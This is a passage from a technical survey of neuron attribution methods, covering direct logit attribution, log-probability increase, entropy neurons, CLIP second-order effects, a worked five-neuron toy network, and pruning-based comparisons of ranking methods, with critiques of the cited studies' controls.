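A neuron whose top token is "tea" contributes nothing to "tea" while its activation is zero. Direct logit attribution therefore multiplies the projection by the activation:

$$\text{DLA}_{i,w} = a_i\,(u_w \cdot v_i)$$

If the product is 0.5 for "are" and 0.1 for "is", and the activation is 3, the neuron adds 1.5 to the "are" logit and 0.3 to the "is" logit, which adds 1.2 to the logit difference.

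Because the final residual stream is a sum, these contributions add up to the model's actual logit. With $x_0$ for the token's initial vector and $A_l$ for the output of attention layer $l$,

$$z_w = u_w \cdot x_0 + \sum_l u_w \cdot A_l + \sum_i a_i\,(u_w \cdot v_i)$$

where the last sum runs over the neurons of all layers. To include the final normalisation, researchers usually treat its scale as a constant, fixed at its value in this run. The formula then accounts for every part of the logit. It gives only direct effects, so it doesn't predict what removing a neuron would do.

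Pan, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformer*, applied this score to LLaVA and InstructBLIP, which convert an image into vectors and pass them to a language model. For each noun in a caption, they ranked every neuron by its contribution to that noun's logit. For the word "church" in one photograph's caption, LLaVA's highest-ranked neuron had "church", "Church", "churches" and the German "Kirche" among its top tokens. When they instead ranked neurons by activation or with an earlier gradient-based method, the top tokens of the highest-ranked neurons had no clear connection to churches.

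Pan and colleagues treat this as evidence that their method is better. Across 1,000 images in LLaVA, the average similarity between the noun and the neurons' top tokens was 0.794 for their method, 0.652 for the gradient method and 0.236 for activation. But the comparison is circular, because direct logit attribution gives high scores to neurons whose output vectors project strongly onto the noun, and those neurons will have the noun near the top of their token lists. A neuron that detects steeples and passes this information to later layers could matter just as much but would score poorly on this test.

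In a more independent test, they added random noise to the output vectors of the five top neurons for a noun. LLaVA's caption for a picture of a tree changed greatly, sometimes into gibberish, while noise in random neurons left it unchanged. This control is weak because the model multiplies the noise by the neuron's activation, which is likely to be small for a random neuron. Noise in any five very active neurons might have been just as damaging.

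### Why one token's logit is not enough

The sign of the amount a neuron adds to a token's logit does not determine whether the token's probability rises or falls. The earlier four-token example from Yu and Ananiadou shows this if one follows the last token as well as the first. Geva and colleagues are therefore wrong to state that a positive amount increases the probability and a negative amount decreases it.

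| Neuron adds | Resulting logits | Resulting probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.03, 0.09, 0.24, 0.64 |
| 3, 1, 1, 1 | 4, 3, 4, 5 | 0.20, 0.07, 0.20, 0.53 |
| 6, 4, 4, 4 | 7, 6, 7, 8 | 0.20, 0.07, 0.20, 0.53 |

In the second row, the neuron adds 1 to the last token's logit, but the token's probability falls from 0.64 to 0.53 because the first token's logit rises more. In the third row, the neuron adds 4 to the last token's logit, and the probability also falls to 0.53. The two neurons have the same effect on the prediction, although direct logit attribution for the first token is twice as large in the third row as in the second.

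The neuron's effect also depends on its activation. Doubling the activation in the second row would make the neuron add 6, 2, 2 and 2, which would raise the first token's probability to 0.64. A negative activation of the same size would lower that probability almost to zero.

### Log-probability increase

To take the competing tokens into account, Yu and Ananiadou measure how much the neuron raises the target's log probability. Let $x$ be the residual stream just before the feed-forward block. The score is

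$$\text{LPI}_i = \log p(w \mid x + a_i v_i) - \log p(w \mid x)$$

where both probabilities come from vocabulary projection. Write $\delta_t = a_i\,(u_t \cdot v_i)$ for the amount that the neuron adds to token $t$'s logit. The log probability of $w$ is its logit minus the logarithm of the softmax's denominator, so

$$\text{LPI}_i = \delta_w - \log \frac{\sum_t e^{z_t + \delta_t}}{\sum_t e^{z_t}} = \delta_w - \log \sum_t p_t\, e^{\delta_t}$$

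where $p_t$ is token $t$'s probability before the neuron's contribution. The first term is direct logit attribution. The second is a kind of average of what the neuron adds to all the tokens, with more weight on tokens that are already likely. In the second row of the table, the first token's score is

$$3 - \log(0.032\,e^3 + 0.968\,e^1) = 3 - 1.19 = 1.81$$

In the third row it is 6 − 4.19, which is also 1.81. The last token's score is −0.19 in both rows, which matches its fall in probability.

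The formula uses these probabilities at the neuron's own layer, without running the later layers, so it measures only a direct effect. The score can also differ from the neuron's direct effect on the final probability. Suppose a neuron in a middle layer adds 3 to the logit of "Paris" and leaves all other logits unchanged, when the probability of "Paris" at that layer is 0.001. Its score is 2.98. If later layers raise the probability of "Paris" to 0.95 even without the neuron's contribution, the same logit increase adds only 0.05 to the final log probability.

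This also affects which layers a method favours. Yu and Ananiadou moved in 60 equal steps from the model's initial vector to its final one and measured the correct token's probability at each step. Its log probability rose fairly steadily over the first 40 steps, but most of the rise in probability came in the last 20. Ranking Llama-7B's neurons by how much they increased the probability therefore picked out neurons in layers 23 to 31, while ranking them by the increase in log probability also found neurons in layers 17 to 22.

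The scores of whole blocks add up exactly, because the log probability after one block is the starting point for the next. Neuron scores add up only approximately, since each neuron is added to $x$ without the others in its layer. Positive and negative neuron scores also largely cancel. For questions about languages, the positive scores of Llama-7B's feed-forward neurons added up to 77.4, but all the scores together came to only 2.5, so the negative scores must add up to about −75. Yu and Ananiadou point out that the sum for the top 100 neurons, 6.4 in this case, is similar in size to the sum for all neurons. The other neurons also make large contributions, but these mostly cancel.

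### A comparison of eight scores

Yu and Ananiadou compared log-probability increase with seven other scores that need only one forward pass. They used trivia questions whose answers were languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers or months. They kept those for which the model ranked the correct token in its top ten predictions and above other words of its type, which left 1,350 sentences for GPT2-large and 3,141 for Llama-7B. For each sentence, they set the parameters of the ten highest-scoring feed-forward neurons to zero and ran the model again. The table gives the average probability of the correct token.

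| How they chose the ten neurons | GPT2-large | Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|
| no neurons removed | 7.1% | 21.5% |
| log-probability increase | 3.4% | 9.2% |
| probability increase | 3.7% | 10.0% |
| log probability from the neuron's contribution alone | 3.6% | 10.8% |
| activation size divided by the token's rank in the neuron's list | 4.0% | 13.0% |
| token's rank in the neuron's list | 5.8% | 18.1% |
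| length of the output vector | 7.1% | 21.3% |
| activation size times length | 8.1% | 22.6% |
| activation size | 8.6% | 22.9% |

Removing the neurons selected by any score that uses the correct token lowered that token's probability. Removing those selected by scores that ignore the token did not, and removing the most active neurons raised its average probability. Yu and Ananiadou suggest that many of these neurons promote competing tokens. But the average log probability fell slightly, from −2.24 to −2.35, so removing them must have raised the correct token's probability on some sentences and sharply lowered it on others.

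The third score in the table ignores the residual stream. Apart from a constant, it equals what the log-probability increase would be if all tokens were equally likely beforehand. The difference between 10.8% and 9.2% therefore indicates how much the method gains from using what the model was already predicting. This gain is much smaller than the gain from using the token at all. Yu and Ananiadou report no margins of error, so the ranking of the top three scores is less certain than the gap between them and the activation-based scores.

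None of the eight scores uses gradients or repeated ablations, which Yu and Ananiadou acknowledge as a limitation. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that log-probability increase is better than gradient times activation or integrated gradients. The removal test does measure more than the score does, because it removes the neurons at every position in the sentence and runs the later layers. The results show that neurons with a large direct effect often have a large total effect too, at least when the researcher removes ten together.

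### From one sentence to a concept

Log-probability increase ranks neurons for one token in one sentence. Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025), in *NEAT*, adapted it to look for neurons associated with a broader concept, such as hate speech. They ran GPT2-large on 2,000 hateful comments from Wikipedia and averaged the last layer's vectors over all tokens and comments. They then fed this average, the concept vector, into the model as if it were a word's embedding. At each layer, they read the probabilities of a list of hateful words with and without each neuron, and added up the absolute changes in log probability:

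$$E_i = \sum_{t \in T} \big|\log p_{\text{without } i}(t) - \log p(t)\big|$$

This replaces thousands of example sentences with one artificial input. But the model's first layer normally receives word embeddings, so it may not handle an average of last-layer vectors sensibly. Because of the absolute value, a neuron that suppresses hateful words scores as highly as one that promotes them.

Kavuri and colleagues set their top ten neurons to zero and measured the log probability the model gave to the last token of ten hateful sentences. The average was −12.2, compared with −10.9 when they removed neurons chosen by log-probability increase. They conclude that their neurons are strongly associated with hate speech. However, GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so guessing uniformly would give −10.8. The altered model did worse than that on all ten sentences, which suggests that removing the neurons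 had damaged its predictions in general. They report no test on neutral sentences and no comparison with random neurons, either of which could have revealed this damage.

Their experiments on gender are more convincing because the effects were selective. They made one concept vector from biographies of people in stereotypically male professions and another from biographies of people in stereotypically female ones. They then looked for neurons that affected words such as "he" and "king" more than "she" and "queen", or the reverse, and checked whether the model gave more probability to male or female words after reading a biography.

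| Neurons removed | Correct for men | Correct for women |
|---|---|---|
| none | 98.4% | 95.1% |
| 1 "male" neuron | 69.2% | 98.6% |
| 1 "female" neuron | 97.6% | 13.9% |
| 11 "male" neurons | 5.0% | 99.2% |
| 11 "female" neurons | 96.5% | 2.9% |

General damage would not explain why each set affects mainly one gender. The neurons clearly help the model produce gendered words, but this isn't the same as storing a stereotype. Kavuri and colleagues conclude from an extra experiment on clusters of neurons that these neurons connect gender with pronouns and don't merely store bias. In another test, on 561 pairs of sentences about Indian stereotypes, removing one neuron of each kind reduced the model's preference for the stereotypical sentence from 61.3% to 50.6%. The model may have become less biased, or worse at using gender at all.

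### Neurons that activate other neurons

A neuron can be essential to an answer without promoting any of the answer's tokens. Yu and Ananiadou distinguish value neurons, which raise the answer's probability directly, from query neurons, which help activate value neurons.

A later neuron's activation depends on the product of its incoming weights $k_i$ and the residual stream. Since the residual stream is a sum, this product is also a sum, and an earlier neuron $j$ supplies the part

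$$k_i \cdot (a_j v_j)$$

Yu and Ananiadou use this number as the query neuron's score. Suppose the product for a ReLU value neuron that promotes "Paris" is 4, and an earlier neuron contributes 3 of that. Without the earlier neuron, the value neuron's activation would fall from 4 to 1, and it would promote "Paris" much less. The earlier neuron could have this effect even if its own projection onto "Paris" were zero.

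They found that feed-forward value neurons receive most of this input from attention layers in the middle and upper parts of the network. The value neurons in those attention layers (here columns of a head's output matrix) depend mainly on feed-forward neurons in lower and middle layers, called query neurons. Setting the top 1,000 of these query neurons to zero reduced the correct token's probability by about 95% in both models, compared with about 1% for 1,000 random neurons.

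The vocabulary lists of query neurons were mostly meaningless, as one would expect if their output feeds other neurons rather than the unembedding matrix. The top query neurons also varied more between sentences than the top value neurons. In Llama-7B, an average of 14% of the top 300 value neurons recurred in most sentences with the same type of answer, compared with 5% of the top 300 query neurons.

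The score is still an approximation because it leaves out the nonlinear function that follows the product and uses only one incoming vector per neuron, although Llama-7B's gated neurons have two. It also covers only one step, so a neuron that activates a query neuron would need another round of scoring, and the number of possible chains grows quickly.

### Neurons that change the model's confidence

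*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studied neurons in the last layer that have a large effect on the prediction even though their output vectors barely change any logit. These neurons have unusually long output vectors. Training penalises large weights, so these vectors would probably have shrunk if they had no use.

Stolfo and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small's unembedding matrix maps about a dozen of the residual stream's 768 directions to almost no change in the logits. The neurons they call entropy neurons write almost entirely in these directions. This makes the residual stream vector longer, so the final normalisation, just before the unembedding, divides it by a larger number. All the logits shrink towards zero, which makes the model less confident.

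Suppose the residual stream has length 10 and produces a logit difference of 3.0 between two tokens. If a neuron adds a perpendicular vector of length 10 that doesn't directly affect the logits, the total length becomes $\sqrt{10^2 + 10^2} = 14.1$. Normalisation then reduces the logit difference to 2.1. If these are the only two tokens, the probability of the more likely one falls from 0.95 to 0.89, but it remains the top prediction.

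Stolfo and colleagues tested this by replacing activations with their averages on 25,600 tokens of web text, once normally and once with the normalisation's scale frozen at its original value. Freezing the scale made no significant difference to the effect of the replacement for 100 random neurons, but for six entropy neurons it removed much of the effect, and in some cases nearly all of it. They found similar neurons in other models, including Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B.

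Direct logit attribution misses these neurons because it treats the scale as constant. It also skips later layers, but that doesn't matter here because the neurons are in the last layer. The gradient method RelP should miss them too, because it freezes the normalisation's denominator. Log-probability increase gives them scores near zero if its formula leaves out the normalisation, as Yu and Ananiadou's does. It would detect their effect if the researcher recomputed the normalisation with and without the neuron, as Kavuri and colleagues do.

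One entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small is especially active on repeated text. When a 100-token passage appears twice, the model becomes very confident about the second copy. Capping the neuron's activation during the second copy at its average from the first reduced the entropy of the model's predictions by up to 70%, so the neuron normally keeps the model from becoming even more confident. On ordinary text, it slightly worsens correct predictions but limits the loss when the model is confidently wrong.

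Stolfo and colleagues also describe token frequency neurons, which do write to the logits. They change each token's logit in proportion to the log of its frequency in the training data. A projection can reveal this, but a list of the top 30 tokens would probably look like unrelated rare or common words. One such neuron in Pythia 410M promotes rare tokens and suppresses common ones. This brings the model's predictions closer to the actual token frequencies, apparently because the model otherwise predicts common tokens too often.

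### Effects that pass through attention

In CLIP, direct effects are even less informative. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, studied the feed-forward neurons in a transformer version of its image encoder. The encoder outputs a vector in a space shared by images and text, so the researchers compare it with text descriptions instead of single tokens. Earlier work had found that the feed-forward layers' direct contribution to this output hardly varies between images.

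They therefore calculated what each neuron contributes through later attention heads. The output comes from one position, and the heads copy information to it from the positions that represent parts of the image. For neuron $i$, the second-order effect is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{h}\sum_{p} (a_{i,p}\,\alpha_{h,p})\; P\,W_h\,v_i$$

Here $h$ runs over all the heads in later layers and $p$ over positions. The neuron's activation at position $p$ is $a_{i,p}$, and $\alpha_{h,p}$ is the attention weight of head $h$ on that position. The matrix $W_h$ describes how the head transforms what it copies, and $P$ converts the result into the shared space. Only the part in brackets depends on the image.

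These effects were sparse. When the researchers replaced each neuron's effect with its average on all but about 2% of the images, accuracy fell only slightly. Each neuron's effect also pointed roughly along a single direction, which they expressed as a combination of text descriptions. One neuron's descriptions included "yacht" and "cabriolet", a type of car, and the images where its effect was strongest showed boats and cars.

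Gandelsman and colleagues used such overlaps to construct misleading images. To make CLIP mistake dogs for deer, they asked an image generator for pictures of dogs together with things that the relevant neurons link to deer. An average of 22.7 out of 100 images fooled CLIP, compared with 6.3 when they derived the links from ordinary ablation and 0.3 when they used random neurons. For the other four pairs of categories, the second-order method fooled CLIP with only 5 to 8 images in 100, but it had the highest success rate for all five pairs.

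Gandelsman and colleagues also compared the two kinds of effect by replacing each with its average for all the neurons in one layer. Ordinary ablation, which lets later layers respond, left CLIP with 52.3% accuracy on a standard image test. Removing only the second-order effects left 29.6%. They attribute the difference to self-repair. But the lower figure comes from a model whose later layers still behave as if the neurons were intact, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy CLIP would lose without them. The second-order calculation also holds the attention weights fixed and leaves out paths through later feed-forward layers, so it would still miss a neuron that mainly changes where a head attends.

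## Why can the measures rank the same neurons differently?

The main methods can rank even five neurons differently. The network below is invented and small enough for a reader to check every score by hand.

### A network with five neurons

Neurons A to E sit in one layer of a model that must choose between "are" and "is". On the sentence of interest, their activations are A = 5, B = 1, C = 1, D = 1 and E = 0. The logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" is

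$$m = -2 + 3B + 2\min(1,\; C + D) + 4E$$

The −2 comes from the rest of the model. B and E write directly to the logits. C and D act through a later unit, which adds up their activations but never outputs more than 1. A does not appear in the formula, so it cannot affect the choice. Here $m$ is −2 + 3 + 2 + 0 = 3, which gives "are" a probability of 0.953.

| Score | Question it answers | A | B | C | D | E |
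|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | How strongly does the neuron fire? | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Output weight | What would one unit of activation write to the logits? | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Direct logit attribution | What does it write to the logits now? | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Zero ablation | How far does $m$ fall without it? | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient | How fast does $m$ change if its activation rises slightly? | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
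| Gradient times activation | How far would $m$ fall without it if the slope stayed the same? | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, all neurons scaled | What is its share of the change from a silent layer? | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last row uses each neuron's average slope as all the neurons rise together from zero. C + D reaches 1 halfway along this path, so the slope for C is 2 in the first half and 0 in the second, which averages 1. The same is true for D. The scores add up to 5, the full change in $m$ from −2 to 3.

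Neuron A ranks first by activation, E by output weight and gradient, and B by every other measure. Each row gives the correct ranking for one question, and using it to answer a different one would be a mistake.

### Activity without influence

Neuron A is the answer if the question is which neuron responds most to this sentence. If A fires only after plural subjects, it is also a good detector of them, even though the model does not use it here.

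A's zeros in the other rows apply only to the choice between "are" and "is". A might matter for a different pair of words, so a researcher who calls it unimportant has to say for which prediction.

### Influence without activity

E is inactive, so removing it changes nothing. But raising its activation by 0.1 would raise $m$ by 0.4, compared with 0.3 for B. E should therefore rank first if the aim is to find a neuron for steering the model, but it should be left out of a ranking meant to explain why $m$ is 3.

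*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the same reversal with two investments. Over ten years, one grows by a factor of 1.05 and the other by a factor of 10. An investor who puts \$100,000 in the first and \$1,000 in the second ends up with \$115,000, of which \$105,000 comes from the first. An extra dollar would still grow more in the second. The paper calls the growth factors local attributions and each investment's final dollar amount a global attribution.

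Ablation gives A and E the same score, so it cannot distinguish a neuron with no influence from a silent one. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, recommends also injecting high activations into silent components. Setting E to 1 raises $m$ from 3 to 7, while changing A has no effect on $m$. However, if E never fires in this kind of sentence, the injection reveals an ability that the model doesn't use there.

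Attribution patching can also bring E into the ranking. If E has an activation of 1 on the contrasting sentence, its score is −4 instead of 0, so its inactivity on the original sentence counts as a cause.

Patching a combination of A and E can be misleading. Suppose that A is 7 on a contrasting sentence and E is 0 on both. Patching either neuron alone leaves $m$ at 3. Some researchers instead patch a direction that mixes several neurons. Patching a direction made of equal parts A and E splits A's difference of 2 between the two neurons, so A rises to 6, E rises to 1 and $m$ rises to 7. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) demonstrates this illusion in a network of three hidden units: one disconnected from the output, one dormant and one that carries the signal. Patching a mixture of the first two has the same effect as patching the third.

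The effect also occurs outside toy networks. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a case in which a language model had to name the person who receives an object. Patching one direction in a feed-forward layer lowered the logit difference by 46.7%, but patching the whole layer changed it by 8%.

### Redundancy

C and D can each bring the later unit to its maximum alone, so zeroing only one of them changes nothing. Zeroing both lowers $m$ to 1 and the probability to 0.731. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses the same arrangement to show how both ablation and gradients can miss important inputs.

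The table compares the actual effect of removing several sets of neurons with the sums of two kinds of score.

| Neurons removed | Actual fall in $m$ | Sum of ablation scores | Sum of integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B and C | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| C and D | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| B, C and D | 5 | 3 | 5 |

No list of five scores could match every row. To match the second row, C must have a score of 0, and by symmetry so must D, but to match the fourth row, their scores must add up to 2. Ancona and colleagues prove that the methods they studied, which include ablation, gradient times input and integrated gradients, can match removals of every size only if the model behaves linearly.

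They also compared the two scores on an image of a handwritten zero, removing pixels one after another, starting with the highest-scoring. At first, the ranking from single-pixel ablation lowered the network's output faster, but after about 20 pixels, the ranking from integrated gradients lowered it more. So ablation scores are the better guide to removing one neuron, while integrated gradients may be better for removing many.

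Mueller recommends testing more varied inputs as one remedy. On a sentence where C fires and D does not, removing C lowers $m$ by 2. Mueller also cautions that, as of 2024, nobody had shown that language models contain components as perfectly redundant as C and D. Components with similar roles usually add to each other's effects, so removing one still makes some difference.

Partial redundancy can still be large. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) trained small four-layer transformers to sort numbers and tested them on longer sequences than they were trained on. Ye then singled out whole attention heads and feed-forward layers that ranked high by gradient but low by ablation. Removing one of these components lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing them together lowered it by 43.8 points.

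Ye describes this as 14 times the damage that the individual results predict, but that figure compares the joint loss with the average loss for one component, not with the sum of the separate losses. Each model had about 3.5 such attention heads, so their separate losses would add up to roughly 11 points. If Ye removed them all at once, the joint loss was closer to four times the prediction, which is still strong evidence of redundancy. The heads also differ from C and D because they have large gradients. Ye's gradient measures how sensitive the model's error is to a component's weights, so part of the mismatch with ablation may come from comparing sensitivity with contribution, as with E and B.

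Even methods that credit redundant neurons can divide the credit differently. If D's activation were 3, $m$ would still be 3. Integrated gradients would now give C 0.5 and D 1.5, because D would supply three quarters of the input that brings the later unit to its maximum. The Shapley value would give C and D 1 each. It averages a neuron's added effect over every order in which the neurons could be switched on, and whichever of C and D comes first adds 2, while the other adds nothing.

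Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) discuss a similar case in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* and concede that the choice between the two answers is somewhat subjective. They argue that integrated gradients is the only method of its type that always treats interchangeable inputs equally. But Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims.

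### Saturation

Saturation can make an influential neuron's gradient zero even without redundancy. Suppose that C is 2 and D is 0. The later unit is still at its maximum, so the gradient for C is zero, as is gradient times activation. But D no longer compensates when C is removed, so $m$ falls by 2. Only ablation detects C's effect here, whereas neither ablation nor the gradient detected it when D was active.

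LRP tries to avoid this by using the ratio of output to input instead of the slope, as in RelP's rule for SiLU. In the original network, the later unit receives 2 and outputs 1, so the ratio is 0.5 and C and D score 1 each, as they do with integrated gradients. An engineer could also build the unit from a ReLU, as

$$\min(1,\; C + D) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - C - D)$$

The ReLU receives −1 and outputs 0. The ratio is now 0, and so are the scores of C and D, although the network computes the same function. Shrikumar and colleagues' method, DeepLIFT, divides the change in output from the baseline by the change in input. With a zero baseline, the ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0. The ratio is 0.5, so C and D get 1 each in both versions. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that DeepLIFT can also give different scores for equivalent networks in other cases.

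The softmax adds its own saturation when the researcher measures probability instead of $m$. At a probability of 0.953, the slope of the probability with respect to $m$ is 0.953 × 0.047, or 0.045.

| Score, measured on probability | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.136 | 0 | 0 | 0.181 |
| Gradient times activation | 0.136 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fall when set to zero | 0.453 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
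| Integrated gradients, all neurons scaled | 0.434 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0 |

Gradient times activation was exact for B when the measure was $m$, but it gives less than a third of B's true effect on probability. For E, the gradient overestimates the effect. It implies that raising E to 1 would add 0.181 to the probability, but the probability is already within 0.047 of 1, and the actual rise is just under 0.047. E still has the largest gradient, although removing B would change the probability about ten times as much as switching E on.

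Separate contributions also interact when measured by their effect on probability. Removing B lowers the probability by 0.453, and removing C and D together lowers it by 0.222. Removing all three lowers it by 0.833, which is more than the sum of 0.675, while the two effects on $m$ add up exactly.

Log probability doesn't solve the problem here. Removing B lowers it by 0.64, but gradient times activation predicts a drop of only 0.14. Yu and Ananiadou's log-probability increase for B is 1.81 if the residual stream before the layer contains only the −2, since adding B then raises $m$ from −2 to 1. This is nearly three times the 0.64 lost by removing B at the end, because the later unit has not yet made "are" likely.

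Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) note in *AtP* that the logit difference may favour gradient estimates because it is linear in the final logits. They used log probability in their tests of attribution patching, partly because a logit difference depends on which wrong answer the researcher chooses.

They also found that a gradient can badly underestimate a neuron's effect when its direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron adds 3.0 to the logit difference directly and later layers respond by subtracting 2.8, for a total effect of 0.2. If the gradient-based estimate of the response is 2.99, an error of 7%, the estimated total is 0.01, one twentieth of the true value. To correct for this, their method GradDrop repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute scores.

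In Pythia 12B, on a prompt about the country Barcelona is in, GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of three important neurons that ordinary attribution patching had missed. Two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, which fits the explanation that direct and indirect effects partly cancelled. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths.

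### Slopes and totals

A better formula could not merge all these scores into one. Compare the original network with a simpler one:

$$m' = 3B + 4E$$

On the sentence of interest, both networks give a logit difference of 3 and have the same slopes for all five neurons. Any method that uses only the model's behaviour near the current activations must therefore give the neurons the same scores in both networks. But with every neuron at zero, the first network gives −2 and the second gives 0. Scores that account for the whole change must add up to 5 in the first network and 3 in the second, so they cannot depend only on behaviour near the current activations.

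*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves a more general result of this kind for scores assigned to a network's inputs. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) recommends comparing local and global scores separately. In a test that removes the top-ranked neurons, for example, E's first place by gradient would count as a failure, even though E is the best of the five neurons for raising $m$.

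## Which methods find the neurons that matter in real models?

Readers can check every score for the five-neuron network against its formula, but nobody has such a formula for a language model. Researchers instead compare methods by changing the model according to each method's ranking of neurons and measuring the effect. In these comparisons, scores that use gradients have mostly beaten scores based only on activations or weights, often by a wide margin. The order among the gradient methods is less settled, and all the results depend on how researchers run the test.

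### How to score a selection

The most direct test is to ablate the neurons that a method ranks highest and measure the damage. Researchers can also ablate all the other neurons, as in the study of grammar circuits, to see whether the top-ranked ones are enough to produce the behaviour. Redundant neurons can be enough for a behaviour even when removing them does no damage.

Removing neurons from the bottom of the ranking tests a different part of the ranking, because a method could find the 100 most important neurons in a model and still order the remaining hundreds of thousands badly. With a good ranking, a researcher should be able to remove many low-ranked neurons before the model's performance drops.

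These tests all need a comparison with random neurons. A layer-matched control picks the same number of random neurons from each layer as the method did. Comparing the two shows whether the method chose well within the layers or only picked layers that tolerate damage.

Researchers also evaluate these methods without intervening on the model. They train a classifier on the selected neurons to see how well the neurons predict some property, or check whether different methods select the same neurons.

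### Agreement between methods

*Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) compares six ways of finding neurons associated with a concept, such as a part of speech. It uses BERT and two related models, and defines a neuron as one of the 768 dimensions of a layer's output. Four methods train a classifier to predict the concept. Lasso uses an L1 penalty, Ridge an L2 penalty and elastic net both, while the Gaussian method fits a normal distribution to the activations. The other two need no classifier. Probeless takes a neuron's average activation on words that have the concept and subtracts its average on other words, and IoU measures overlap in much the same way as Network Dissection.

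The first test was the usual one, in which a new classifier predicts the part of speech from the selected neurons alone. The table shows its accuracy for BERT.

| Neurons chosen by | 30 neurons | 100 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 95% | 98% |
| Lasso | 93% | 96% |
| Probeless | 92% | 96% |
| IoU | 91% | 95% |
| random choice | 81% | 92% |

Ridge ranked first, but the test resembles the method, since Ridge selects the neurons that a linear classifier relies on most and the test is another linear classifier. Fan and colleagues make the same complaint about Lasso, though Lasso never led Probeless by more than one point. The test is also insensitive, since 100 random neurons did as well as the top 30 from Probeless.

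They therefore proposed to let the methods vote. If $S_m$ is the set of top neurons from method $m$, the overlap between two methods is

$$o(m_1, m_2) = \frac{|S_{m_1} \cap S_{m_2}|}{|S_{m_1} \cup S_{m_2}|}$$

A method's AvgOverlap is its average overlap with all the other methods. NeuronVote gives each neuron more points the higher the methods rank it, uses the points to build a joint list, and measures how much each method's own list overlaps with it. Probeless scored highest on both measures in BERT. Its AvgOverlap was 0.27, compared with 0.26 for elastic net, 0.24 for Lasso, 0.18 for Ridge, 0.16 for IoU, 0.09 for the Gaussian method and 0.02 for random neurons. Fan and colleagues hypothesise that neurons found by several methods are more informative, and they treat agreement between methods as a sign of correctness.

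Similar methods can win such a vote by agreeing with each other. Suppose each method's score is its average overlap with the other methods. If two of three methods overlap by 0.9 with each other and by 0.1 with the third, they each score 0.5 and the third scores 0.1, even if only the third is right. Fan and colleagues call such a group a lobby and recommend including methods with different theoretical bases. Three of the six methods in their own vote are the same kind of classifier with different penalties. However, none of these three won, and the two methods without classifiers did not agree especially well with each other, so a lobby doesn't fully explain the result.

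A more basic problem is that all six methods look for neurons whose activations correlate with a concept, and none uses a gradient or an intervention. Even if the methods agreed perfectly, that would not show whether the model uses those neurons.

### Removing the lowest-ranked rows

Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, compared causal and non-causal scores by intervention. They used three Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. They use "neuron" to mean one row of any weight matrix in an attention or feed-forward block, which produces one number of that matrix's output. In a further experiment, the source of "refusal" in the title, they look for the parts of a model that affect whether it refuses harmful requests.

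Llama 3.1 8B has 1,376,256 of these rows. Two thirds of them are the incoming vectors $g_i$ and $k_i$ of hidden feed-forward neurons. Setting either vector to zero makes the neuron's activation zero, because the activation is a product of two factors.

They scored the rows in seven ways:

- at random;
- by the average size of the weights in the row;
- by an adapted version of Wanda, a pruning method that multiplies each weight's size by the typical size of its input;
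- by the average size of the row's output, which they call mean activation;
- by LRP;
- by integrated gradients with a zero baseline and 16 steps;
- by the average of the LRP and integrated-gradients ranks.

They used 128 Wikipedia passages to compute the scores that need data, and ranked all of a model's rows together. They then set the lowest-ranked rows to zero, without retraining, and measured perplexity on 256 other passages. The table shows the results of zeroing the lowest 30%.

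| Score | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing removed | 16.5 | 13.3 | 10.6 | 18.6 | 19.0 |
| LRP | 288 | 599 | 830 | 724 | 514 |
| integrated gradients | 603 | 993 | 98 | 229 | 135 |
| average of both ranks | 149 | 120 | 66 | 187 | 141 |
| mean activation | 94,000 | 90,000 | 140,000 | 66,000 | 188 million |
| Wanda | 359,000 | 347,000 | 360,000 | 19.5 million | 907,000 |
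| weight size | 364,000 | 48,000 | 1.05 million | 7.4 million | 317,000 |
| random | 548,000 | 102,000 | 762,000 | 7.2 million | 3.2 billion |

Guessing uniformly among Llama 3's roughly 128,000 tokens would give a perplexity of about 128,000, so the models in the last four rows of the table have stopped working. Attribution rankings did far better in every model but still caused serious damage. In Llama 3.1 8B, average accuracy on eight standard tests fell from 67.1% to 38.3% with integrated gradients and to 29.2% with LRP. Removing random rows left it at 31.6%, so LRP was no better than random selection on this measure.

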